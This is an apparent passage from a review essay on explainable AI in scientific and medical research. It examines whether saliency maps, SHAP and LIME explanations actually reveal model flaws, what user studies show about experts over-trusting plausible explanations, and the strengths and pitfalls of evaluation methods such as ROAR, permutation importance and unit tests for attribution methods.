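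*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends post hoc explanations against a different criticism. Some critics call them mere rationalisations because a method such as LIME fits a simple model that works differently from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replies that scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, but still helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Similarly, LIME can leave out most of a network's complexity and still show which features made a difference to a prediction.

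This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect faithfulness. However, LIME idealises the black box, so it helps a scientist understand the black box. The gas law is also easier to use safely because physicists know when it fails. People who look at a LIME plot rarely know when the plot is unreliable.

Oh's own defence of post hoc explanations is more ambitious, because it concerns understanding the world. It requires explanations to be true within stated limits, a condition Oh calls "bounded factivity". Oh admits that the paper gives no measurable criteria for setting those limits and relies mainly on one case study, the diabetes research on pancreatic tissue.

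That study's finding about fat cells rests on measurements of tissue, so it would stand even if the original heatmaps had been unfaithful. The explanations helped by suggesting where to look. Read this way, Oh's defence is compatible with the later argument by Oh and Jin. Mengaldo is also optimistic about using explanations for discovery, but assumes from the start that the model is causal, which a scientist would need to establish.

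### Could neural networks earn trust as climate models did?

Scientists rely on physics-based climate models that are also too complex for anyone to follow in full. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that scientists came to trust these models partly because they could trace successes and failures to particular components. They distinguish this component-level understanding from knowing that a model performs well, and from making sense of how its outputs depend on its inputs, which is all that SHAP and saliency maps provide.

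In 1995, for example, researchers found that several climate models implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction in part of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the way the models represented clouds. When they replaced the models' figures for how clouds affect radiation with observed ones, the heat flowed towards the pole, as it should. More recently, the climate model CESM2 became unstable when scientists simulated the last ice age. Going back to an earlier version of the component for cloud particles solved the problem, and the scientists then found and corrected errors in the particle concentrations.

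O'Loughlin and colleagues give three examples of similar understanding in neural networks. In one, Beucler and colleagues added layers that force a network to conserve energy and water when it simulates convection. A network without these layers was more accurate in a climate like the training data but did worse in a climate 4°C warmer. The researchers knew why the constrained network obeyed the conservation laws because they had designed the layers to enforce them.

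Another group's weather network made forecasts that became unstable after about ten days. The group traced this to the Fourier transform, an operation that treats the Earth's surface as flat and so causes problems at the poles. Replacing it with a version designed for a sphere kept the model stable for up to a year. A saliency map might have shown something odd near the poles, but it wouldn't have identified the operation responsible.

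The remaining example is a network that generates images. Researchers found groups of neurons that controlled particular objects, such as trees or doors, and confirmed this by switching the neurons on and off.

So researchers can apply the standard to parts of a neural network, but these examples don't show that they can apply it to what the network has learned about the world. In both the weather and climate examples, people understood the component because they had chosen it. The conservation layers guarantee that energy balances, but the other layers could still represent convection badly. A network that was only penalized during training for breaking the conservation laws also did well in the warmer climate, so the good performance didn't depend on the conservation layers.

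Understanding and fixing one component made the spherical weather network, SFNO, stable, but did not make everything it learned physically sensible. Its forecast of the cyclone Xynthia depended partly on conditions high in the atmosphere, for no known physical reason.

The image network comes closer, because its developers discovered the components after training. But studying the neurons that draw trees can teach us how the network draws, not how trees grow. Understanding a model's components is still understanding a model, so Oh and Jin's argument applies here too.

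Climate models have an advantage here because scientists usually design each component to represent a real process, such as cloud formation, and can often measure that process separately. The 1995 test worked because observations of clouds could replace the models' own figures. Usually, nobody can separately measure what a neural network's hidden layer is supposed to represent. *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) suggests one reason for this difference, arguing that people build machine-learning models mostly without using theories from the field being modelled.

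Physics-based models don't fully meet the standard either. Their components interact, so a model's overall behaviour isn't simply the sum of its parts. O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that these models can also be right for the wrong reasons. In *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, O'Loughlin (2026) accepts that explanations based on components will always be incomplete. These explanations are still useful because they let scientists ask more what-if questions, such as whether an instability would disappear if they changed one part of the model.

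A hybrid model may be the most promising option, and O'Loughlin and colleagues also recommend developing one. If a neural network handles only convection inside a physics-based climate model, its outputs are physical quantities such as heating and moistening. Scientists can compare these with observations or detailed simulations, or replace the network and see what changes. They can therefore test the network in much the same way as the clouds in 1995, even if they never understand its hidden layers.

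## Do experts notice when a plausible explanation is wrong?

Weak evidence does little harm if people treat it as weak, but confirmation bias makes that difficult. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. An expert with this bias accepts an explanation of a black-box model because it matches their beliefs, without checking whether it is faithful to the model. They then count the match as a test that the model has passed.

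Experts can become far too confident in a model when its explanation matches what they know. The match is weak evidence if most flawed models would also have produced an acceptable explanation, but an expert who assumes that flawed models rarely do so will be very confident in the model.

Working with data for a living doesn't seem to prevent people from accepting a plausible but wrong explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a tool for additive models, and surveyed 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Someone who can't describe a plot accurately can still see whether the feature they expected is at the top.

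### Doctors, students and butterflies

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether people care more about an explanation's faithfulness or its agreement with what they know. The participants, 22 doctors and 22 computer science students, each worked on three image tasks.

Two tasks used butterflies so that the researchers could control who was an expert. They taught only the students to tell male monarchs from females, and taught both the students and the doctors to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. The third task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers gave no training for it, so only the doctors were experts.

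Each task had four images. Participants classified each image themselves, then saw a heatmap and its faithfulness score, and said whether they would recommend or reject the model. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The heatmap highlighted either the right part of the image or an irrelevant part. The four images covered all four combinations of score and heatmap, and the researchers said that each came from a different model with 97% accuracy.

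The researchers scored the answers from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). These are the average changes in trust, with an asterisk where the paper reports a statistically significant effect:

| Participants and task | Agreement, when faithful | Agreement, when unfaithful | Faithfulness, when the map agrees | Faithfulness, when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, chest X-rays | +1.81* | +1.11* | +0.82 | +0.11 |
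| Students, chest X-rays | +0.23 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
| Students (taught), monarch sexes | +1.50* | +1.05* | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Doctors (not taught), monarch sexes | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80* |

Agreement with medical knowledge raised the doctors' trust by 1.11 points even when the heatmap had a faithfulness score of only 0.05. That is about 60% of the effect it had when the explanation was faithful. A faithful explanation gives a doctor some reason to prefer a model that relies on the right part of the lung. But a heatmap that scores 0.05 barely describes the model, so its agreement with medical knowledge should make almost no difference. One doctor wrote that the heatmaps were "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

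The students did much the same with the butterflies, so the effect isn't limited to doctors. A short lesson about monarchs was enough to produce it.

Han and colleagues also conclude that people without domain knowledge rely on faithfulness instead, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four relevant differences was significant, and on the X-rays the students hardly responded to anything.

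The doctors may also have given faithfulness some weight. The 0.82-point effect had a p-value of 0.0026, which would be significant in a single test, but the researchers ran 36 tests and so used a stricter threshold. The paper gives that threshold as 0.0001, apparently a misprint, since 0.05/36 is 0.0014. The 1.11-point effect had a p-value of about 0.0002, which is below 0.0014 but not below 0.0001. The appendix may contain another error, because it lists the same two test statistics (5.78 and 4.50) for the doctors' X-ray results as for one group in the monarch–viceroy task, although the average effects differ.

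The experiment used small groups and fictional models. The researchers drew the heatmaps in Adobe Illustrator to be clearly right or clearly wrong, whereas real maps are usually more ambiguous. The doctors had years of experience reading X-rays but had only just learned what the faithfulness score meant. Still, having a score made their task easier than it is in practice, because most published heatmaps and SHAP plots come without one.

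### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw an explanation of a prediction about a bird's species and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

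| Explanation | Correct predictions that participants believed | Wrong predictions that participants believed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet (heatmap built from small patches) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet (similar patches from training images) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree (similar patches arranged in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |

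The last column divides the first percentage by the second. If half of the predictions are correct, a convincing GradCAM map raises the probability that a given prediction is correct from 50% to only about 52%.

Participants did better in another task, which let them compare GradCAM maps for four possible species. They chose the correct species 71.2% of the time when the model had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, about as often as by guessing. The maps therefore helped most when participants could have been right by accepting the model's answer.

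In a version with everyday photographs, telling participants what each photograph showed didn't help either. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels may have made people prefer maps that fitted the object neatly, though the drop is too small to be sure it is real.

Participants nevertheless valued the explanations enough to give up some accuracy for them, especially in high-risk uses. For a low-risk use, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate, on average. For a high-risk use, such as self-driving cars, it would have to be 10.9% more accurate.

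These participants weren't bird experts. Doctors have more knowledge to apply, but that knowledge did not help them much in Jin, Fatehi and colleagues' *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, where 35 neurosurgeons and trainees graded brain tumours on up to 25 MRI scans each. On their own, they were right 82.5% of the time. Seeing the predictions of a model with 88% accuracy raised this to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

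The doctors improved mainly by changing their answers to match the model's. Unfaithful heatmaps probably weren't the main problem, because the researchers had chosen the most faithful of 16 explanation methods. They think that the maps failed to help because they showed where the model had looked but gave no reasons that a doctor could check. On one scan that the model got wrong, the doctors gave the explanation an average of 6.65 out of 10 for matching their clinical judgement. On one that it got right, they gave 3.13. (The researchers note a possible problem with the official diagnosis of the first scan.)

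A newer survey of 33 physicians had a similar result. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, report that 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses across all the explanation methods tested. The physicians clearly preferred a written report combined with a box around the relevant area, but they rated it on qualities such as speed and completeness, which don't show whether it helps anyone catch a mistake.

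### The case against plausibility as a criterion

The central argument of *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* is that if experts accept wrong predictions because the explanations look right, choosing explanation methods for their plausibility could make the problem worse. People ask for explanations partly to find out when a model is wrong. A method that makes every explanation more plausible, whether or not the prediction is correct, hides the signs of error. The paper compares this to rewarding a reviewer for making the work under review look good.

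In the paper's example, a model is right 90% of the time, and its developers choose the most plausible of several explanation methods. As a result, doctors accept its predictions in an extra 5% of cases. Plausibility is unrelated to correctness here, so a tenth of these extra predictions are wrong, and doctors accept wrong predictions in an additional 0.5% of all cases.

One could object that the doctors also accept a correct prediction in another 4.5% of cases. If they would have been right less than 90% of the time on their own, their overall accuracy improves. The paper accepts this but replies that they could never do better than the model alone. Suppose that the doctor and the model have accuracies $h$ and $m$, and that the doctor accepts a share $a_r$ of the model's right predictions and $a_w$ of its wrong ones. The doctor decides the remaining cases alone, and is equally accurate whether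 or not the model was right. Their combined accuracy is then

$$t = m\,a_r + h\,\bigl[1 - m\,a_r - (1-m)\,a_w\bigr]$$

If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, $a_r$ and $a_w$ equal the same value, $a$. Then $t = a\,m + (1-a)\,h$, which always lies between the doctor's accuracy and the model's.

Suppose a doctor is 80% accurate, a model is 90% accurate, and the doctor accepts the model's predictions at the rates found for GradCAM in the bird experiment. Out of 1,000 cases, the doctor would accept 652 of the model's 900 right predictions and 67 of its 100 wrong ones. The doctor would decide the other 281 cases alone and get 225 right. The total would be 877 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the model by itself. To beat the model without accepting more of its right predictions, the doctor would have to accept fewer than 38% of its wrong ones, instead of 67%.

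The argument depends on plausible explanations increasing acceptance, and the neurosurgeons' data support this. They rated the explanation 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final answer agreed with the model's, and 3.82 when it didn't. The paper's estimate, adjusted for the difficulty of each scan, is that a plausible explanation raised agreement from 77% to 94%. However, agreeing with the model may have caused some of the higher ratings, because the doctors rated how well each explanation matched their own judgement at the same stage as they gave their final answer.

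The paper also compared 16 explanation methods on 370 predictions about brain tumours. It measured plausibility as the share of the highlighting that fell inside the tumour's outline. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the probability the model assigned to the correct answer by more than 0.75. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to produce misleading explanations more often, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

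That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because an explanation counts as misleading only if its plausibility is above 0.75, and a method whose maps rarely reach that level can't produce many. More plausible methods will usually produce more convincing explanations of both right and wrong predictions. The result does show that choosing a method for its plausibility brings more misleading explanations, but the harm depends on whether plausibility rises equally for right and wrong predictions.

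The evidence is mixed. The same research group had earlier found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions on two medical imaging tasks. In another study of brain tumours, the group found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the model's probability for the correct answer. Plausibility may therefore carry a little information about whether a prediction is right.

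This is no argument against training a model to use sensible features. The paper compares an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there. Faithful explanations will become more plausible if the model learns better features, but changing only the explanation method may make explanations more plausible without changing the model.

### Why experts still want plausible explanations

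Not everyone accepts the critique. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility a necessary condition for every purpose of explanation. *MedPAIR* (2025), which compares the information that physician trainees and language models find relevant to medical questions, argues that a match between the two lets physicians judge how reliable a model's suggestions are. The group behind the critique had earlier taken a similar view in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), in which doctors were meant to find potential errors by judging an explanation's plausibility.

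The best reason for this view is that experts need something to compare an explanation with. For example, the highlighted letters on the COVID-19 X-rays looked like a fault only because people knew that letters aren't symptoms.

Experts do react when explanations look wrong. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a model for diagnosing a muscle disease, radiologists complained that the heatmaps were too broad and highlighted the wrong places. Five of the seven clinicians fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. Heatmaps also made people slightly more doubtful in the experiment with planted shortcuts.

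People can also distrust a good model because its explanations are bad. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes an image-classification study in which implausible explanations led participants to underestimate the system's accuracy. The clinicians who rejected the muscle-disease model may have made the same mistake.

Explanations work better as warnings when people can recognise the model's fault in them. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, on non-experts viewing biased models. The better people understood an explanation, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted the model. The researchers then changed the design of the plots and confirmed that the relationship was causal.

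Conversely, the same study found that changing a plot so that people perceived less bias raised their trust, even when they still understood the plot well and the model was no fairer. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) makes a similar point about persuasive additions to an explanation. One addition it tested was a set of accuracy statistics, which a careful developer might include in good faith.

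The critique and the reply are largely compatible. Defenders of plausibility point out that domain knowledge helps experts notice explanations that look wrong. The critics are concerned with explanations that look right, which the same knowledge can make an expert less likely to suspect. Even the critique allows researchers to keep measuring plausibility, provided they use it to test whether implausible explanations accompany errors.

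### Do any remedies work?

One possible remedy is to show people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with a language model's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

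The paper reports precision and recall, from which one can work out how often each group accepted right and wrong answers:

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.1 |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
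| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.2 |

Only the two-sided explanation noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, from 53% to 47%, while raising acceptance of right ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the drop is smaller than its standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. The difference in acceptance of wrong answers between the one-sided explanation (58%) and the two-sided one (47%) is more suggestive but still not conclusive.

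Palod and colleagues describe the one-sided explanations and the written reasoning as persuasive but not informative, though their figures suggest a milder conclusion. People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides and better than the 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. However, they accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than those who saw both sides. In medicine, for example, that would be worse if accepting a wrong diagnosis does more harm than rejecting a right one.

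More specific explanations may help too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI systems. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the system's by 12%. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which people relied on a system less blindly when they had to engage with its explanation before deciding, or when the explanation showed where the system might fail.

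It is easier to make people more sceptical of AI advice than to help them judge when to trust it. Palod and colleagues cite a study of advice from language models in which several interventions reduced over-reliance, but none helped people rely on the advice when they should. Experience with AI may have a partly similar effect. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the system misled people with AI experience into changing their answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. But the experienced people were also a little less likely to switch when they were wrong and the system was right (47.1% against 51.0%).

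It is unclear whether a two-sided explanation would help an expert who already has a strong opinion. The participants in the experiment with science problems mostly had no view of their own to defend, but a radiologist or a geotechnical engineer usually has one. A SHAP plot also doesn't include an opposing argument. To get one, an engineer would have to work out what the plot would look like if the model were flawed, preferably before seeing the actual plot.

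## Which checks would a flawed model fail?

An engineer can begin to design a test by working out in advance what a flawed model's plot would look like. Some tests check only the explanation method, so a badly flawed model can pass them. Others check the model, but each covers only certain faults.

### Deleting what the explanation highlights

Researchers usually test whether an explanation reflects the model by deleting the inputs the explanation ranks highest, which should reduce accuracy more than deleting random ones.

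Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found a serious problem with this test. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like them.

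Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains five new networks from scratch and averages their accuracy. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are deleted, the better the method. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than picking pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

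To test ROAR itself, the researchers made data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless ones as most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were a good one. When they retrained, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

Retraining, though, tests a new model instead of the one being explained. Suppose an X-ray model uses only a hospital tag, and cloudy lungs predict the illness equally well. A faithful heatmap highlights the tag. If the tag is deleted from the test images, this model fails. If it is also deleted from the training images and the model is retrained, the new network learns to use the lungs and does as well as before, so the faithful heatmap looks useless under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant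 copy of the information is removed. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, also warn that retraining can mislead when features are highly correlated.

A heatmap can also get a good ROAR score for reasons unrelated to the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring heatmaps before scoring them improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring can't add information about the model, because the filter uses only the heatmap.

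The shape of the deleted area seems to be responsible. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. A network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't guess a bird's missing head that way. ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce such problems, had the same bias.

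Some deletion scores are even easier to game. Average Drop multiplies the image by the heatmap, to keep only the highlighted parts, and measures how much the model's confidence falls. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point out that a map highlighting everything gets the best possible score. An almost uniform grey map did about as well as real heatmaps, even on a combined score meant to penalise such tricks.

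A model that relies on a shortcut doesn't fail any of these tests, because they evaluate the explanation, not the model. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a tumour classifier whose positive training images all have a small cross at the bottom. A heatmap that highlights the cross is correct and should score well, though a doctor might call it bad.

### Changing inputs that belong together

For data in tables, analysts often shuffle a feature instead of deleting it. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one feature among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows:

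$$\hat\nu_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}L\bigl(y_n,f(x_n^{(j)})\bigr)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}L\bigl(y_n,f(x_n)\bigr)$$

Here $L$ measures the error on one case, and $x_n^{(j)}$ is case $n$ with somebody else's value for feature $j$.

If features are correlated, a value taken from another person may not fit the rest of someone's data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. SHAP has the same problem when it fills in missing features from the whole dataset.

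Shuffling a feature can create impossible cases, such as a retired child, and nothing in the training data determines what a model should output for them. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that this makes permutation methods misleading when a flexible model is trained on correlated features. For example, two river gauges a kilometre apart might always read within 10 centimetres of each other. Two flood models could agree on all real readings and still differ greatly when one gauge reads 3 metres more than the other. Shuffling one gauge's readings would then make that gauge look far more important in one model than in the other, because the shuffled data includes pairs of readings that can't occur.

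Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricting the shuffle. For the gauges, an analyst would predict one reading from the other, shuffle only the small differences between the predicted and actual readings, and add them back to the predictions. Before doing this, they convert each feature to a standard bell-curve scale, which keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the data if the features depend on one another in a particular way (a Gaussian copula).

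However, a restricted shuffle measures only the information that a feature doesn't share with the others. If a hospital tag appears on exactly those X-rays that show cloudy lungs, shuffling the tag among X-rays with the same lung finding changes nothing. The tag then gets an importance of zero, even if the model uses nothing else.

So it matters whether a combination of features is impossible or merely missing from the data. An X-ray with clear lungs and a tag can exist, and DeGrave and colleagues learned a great deal from similar images they made by swapping markers. A model's prediction for a retired child doesn't matter, because no such person exists.

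### Unit tests for explanation methods

Unit tests check small pieces of code on inputs whose correct result is already known. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attribution methods. It uses small neural networks with weights set by hand, so we know how each network works and what a correct attribution would be.

Each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In one, a feature cancels another, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. In another, the effect of a feature depends on a second feature, as salary might count differently towards a credit score for older and younger people. A third uses a feature whose zero value matters, like a heart rate of zero. These are the average squared errors of five methods, where 0 is perfect:

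| Method | One feature cancels another | Effect depends on another feature | Zero value matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |

Input × gradient fails the last test because it gives any feature with a value of zero an attribution of zero. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, but one had more than eight times the error of the other when features cancelled. Researchers who report only that they used "SHAP" leave out the choice of estimator, which can matter a good deal.

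The tests also exposed a software fault. One network had features that raised the score of every class equally, so they couldn't affect its prediction and should have received no credit. DeepLIFT, a method related to integrated gradients, gave them a lot of credit when the researchers ran it from the popular library Captum. The average error was 62.9, and it fell to zero when they applied a normalisation step where the method's inventors had recommended it. An analyst using Captum's default settings would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

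Lee and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognise shapes and dinosaurs against textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds didn't predict the answer, integrated gradients put 95% of the attribution on the object. When they did, the share fell to 53%, while average test accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. The explanation therefore revealed a shortcut that raised test accuracy. But for a different type of network, the share was only 68% even with uninformative backgrounds, so an analyst who saw 68% would need a comparison model of the same type to interpret it.

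Lee and colleagues accept that a method may do well on hand-built networks and badly on real ones. Failure on a hand-built network is more informative than success. A method that can't handle two features cancelling in a tiny network is a poor choice for a medical model in which drugs mask symptoms.

### From an expectation to a test

To test interpretations like that of the clinician who saw fatty liver in a heatmap, Cinà and colleagues propose a procedure called semantic match. One of their experiments used images of four to nine squares and rectangles, one of them red. A network had to say whether the red shape was big or small compared with the others, and it was right 91.5% of the time. The procedure works like this:

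1. Write the expectation in the form "if A, then B". For example, if the network's answer is correct, at least 10% of the attribution falls on the red shape.
2. Find the images that satisfy A and explain the network's answer for each with SHAP.
3. Choose a measure of distance between explanations that ignores everything irrelevant to the expectation. Here it is the difference in the red shape's share, so shares of 40% and 10% are 0.3 apart.
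4. Pick an explanation that satisfies the expectation as a reference point, and calculate the median distance of the explanations from it. A small median means that most explanations resemble the reference. Repeat this with other reference points.
5. Calculate an AUC for how well the distances separate explanations that satisfy B from those that don't.

Counting the explanations that satisfy B does not show how far the others fall short. If 70 of 100 explanations meet a 30% threshold, the other 30 could all have shares of 29% or all have shares of zero, and the count would be the same.

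The choice of distance matters too. In a test on a small table of invented data, the median distance was 0.20 when the researchers included a feature unrelated to their expectation, and 0.09 when they left it out.

The expectation that at least 10% would fall on the red shape and the opposite expectation, that less than 5% would, both got a high AUC and small distances. An analyst who had tested only the first might have concluded that the network was working as intended. Cinà and colleagues rightly concluded that the red shape's share was always small. Explanations with shares of 4% and 12% are close together, whichever one is the reference. The procedure therefore needs to include an opposing expectation, or at least the plain count alongside the distances.

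They then widened the expectation to include the largest and smallest shapes, since only these and the red shape determine the correct answer. Together the three generally got less than half the attribution, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations. That may be true, but a network has to examine the other shapes to find the largest and smallest. Altering a middle-sized shape, without changing which shapes were largest and smallest, would have been a more direct test.

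The procedure worked better on a flaw the researchers had created themselves. They trained one language model to answer questions using passages in which the answer was always in the first sentence, and another using passages with answers spread throughout. The first sentence consistently got around half of the attribution in the biased model, but usually got about 10% in the other, with much more variation.

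Cinà and colleagues note that semantic match assumes the explanations are reasonably faithful. In the image experiments, it also tests only where the attribution falls. A network that responds to an irrelevant pattern inside the liver fat would satisfy "at least 80% of the attribution falls on the fat", so the clinician's original mistake would go undetected. To catch it, the clinician would need to change the fat's appearance while keeping the rest of the image the same.

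### Looking for faults in the model

Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026) want researchers to test trained models much more directly. They wrote their white paper, *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, for a US National Academies survey of earth science covering 2028 to 2037. They are most concerned about foundation models, large networks trained on weather and climate data and then adapted to other tasks, such as forecasting air pollution. These models may do well on standard benchmarks without representing the processes involved.

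One of their examples is a model that predicts ground-level ozone. Ozone tends to be high on hot days, so the model could do well by learning this correlation. It would then fail when wildfire smoke or a change in emissions altered the relationship. Researchers can look for this fault by scoring the model separately on smoky days.

A larger error on those days wouldn't prove that the model relies on temperature, because smoky days may simply be harder to predict. Comparing the model with a conventional chemistry model on the same days would help distinguish these explanations. A small error would rule out this shortcut but no others. To test for another shortcut, somebody has to suspect a correlation before they can find days on which it doesn't hold.

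Another check is to change an input and see whether the forecast responds plausibly. More emissions of a pollutant should generally mean more of it in the air. Kelp and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible response doesn't prove that a model uses the physical mechanism. Many models also don't take the relevant quantity as an input, so they can't be tested this way.

Researchers can also compare outputs with physical laws. After training on atmospheric chemistry, Microsoft's foundation model Aurora accurately forecasts individual pollutants up to five days ahead. But its forecasts don't preserve the relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone that sunlight-driven reactions create. In some places it predicts a negative concentration, which is impossible. Scoring each pollutant separately wouldn't reveal that the forecasts are inconsistent with one another.

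As with Kumar's rules, a useless model can pass a check for conservation of mass, since a forecast that nothing will ever change conserves mass perfectly. Kelp and colleagues propose a reporting standard that would be harder to satisfy because it combines several kinds of evidence. Developers would report how closely a model conserves mass, whether a specified change in emissions has the expected effect, and how accurate the model is in ordinary and extreme conditions. They would also publish how they processed the training data.

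For large models, Kelp and colleagues prefer this post hoc validation to building in physical laws. They argue that scientists know only some of the relevant laws, and that imposing those could stop a model from learning something new. In smaller models, physical constraints haven't consistently improved accuracy or stability. Most constraints are also soft, meaning that training discourages violations but doesn't prevent them, so researchers would still have to test the finished model.

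These are good reasons to test every model, but weaker reasons to leave one unconstrained. A test can find a violation but not prevent it, and may miss it, as Kumar's grid search did. A layer that enforces conservation of energy exactly prevents violations of that law. Developers could use such layers for the few laws they are sure of and test whether the model obeys the rest.

### Comparing equally accurate models

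Equally accurate models can rely on different features. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore point to a method by Fisher and colleagues that calculates a feature's importance in every model nearly as accurate as the best one and reports the whole range. If shuffling elevation adds 2 centimetres to the error of one flood model and 30 to the error of another that was equally accurate before the shuffling, we can't tell from the data how much a good model must rely on elevation.

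This comparison can catch a fault that arose by accident in one training run, because most of the other models won't share it. It is much worse at catching a shortcut that improves accuracy on the available data, because the most accurate models will all use the shortcut and the narrow range will look reassuring. Training a model without the suspected feature can help. If accuracy hardly changes, the feature wasn't necessary for the other models' accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the feature needs further examination, because it could be a cause or a shortcut.

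### When agreement is strong evidence

Agreement with domain knowledge is strong evidence when a flawed model would probably have failed to produce it. To get such evidence, researchers need to write down a specific expectation and choose an explanation method before they see any explanation. For example, they could predict that a street half a metre lower than its flooded neighbour gets about half a metre more water, rather than just that elevation matters, which would fit almost any flood model. They also need an intervention or new data, because an explanation and an expert can agree and both be wrong about the world.

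*Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (Weilert, Brennan et al., 2026), a study of how mouse stem cells open up their DNA, meets most of these conditions. Much of a cell's DNA is wound around proteins, which makes it hard to reach. Other proteins, called transcription factors, attach to short DNA sequences called motifs, and some of them help unwind the DNA nearby. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the sequence alone how accessible each stretch of DNA would be.

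They then used DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, to find the motifs that contributed to the predictions. One motif differed from its standard pattern in five of its 15 letters. The network predicted that changing two letters would remove the motif's contribution. When the researchers made this change in living cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the DNA around the motif became significantly less accessible.

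A second experiment tested a more surprising prediction. Two copies of a motif for the transcription factor Sox2, identical in sequence, lie near the gene *Akr1cl*. The network predicted that removing the copy close to several other motifs would reduce accessibility more than removing the other copy.

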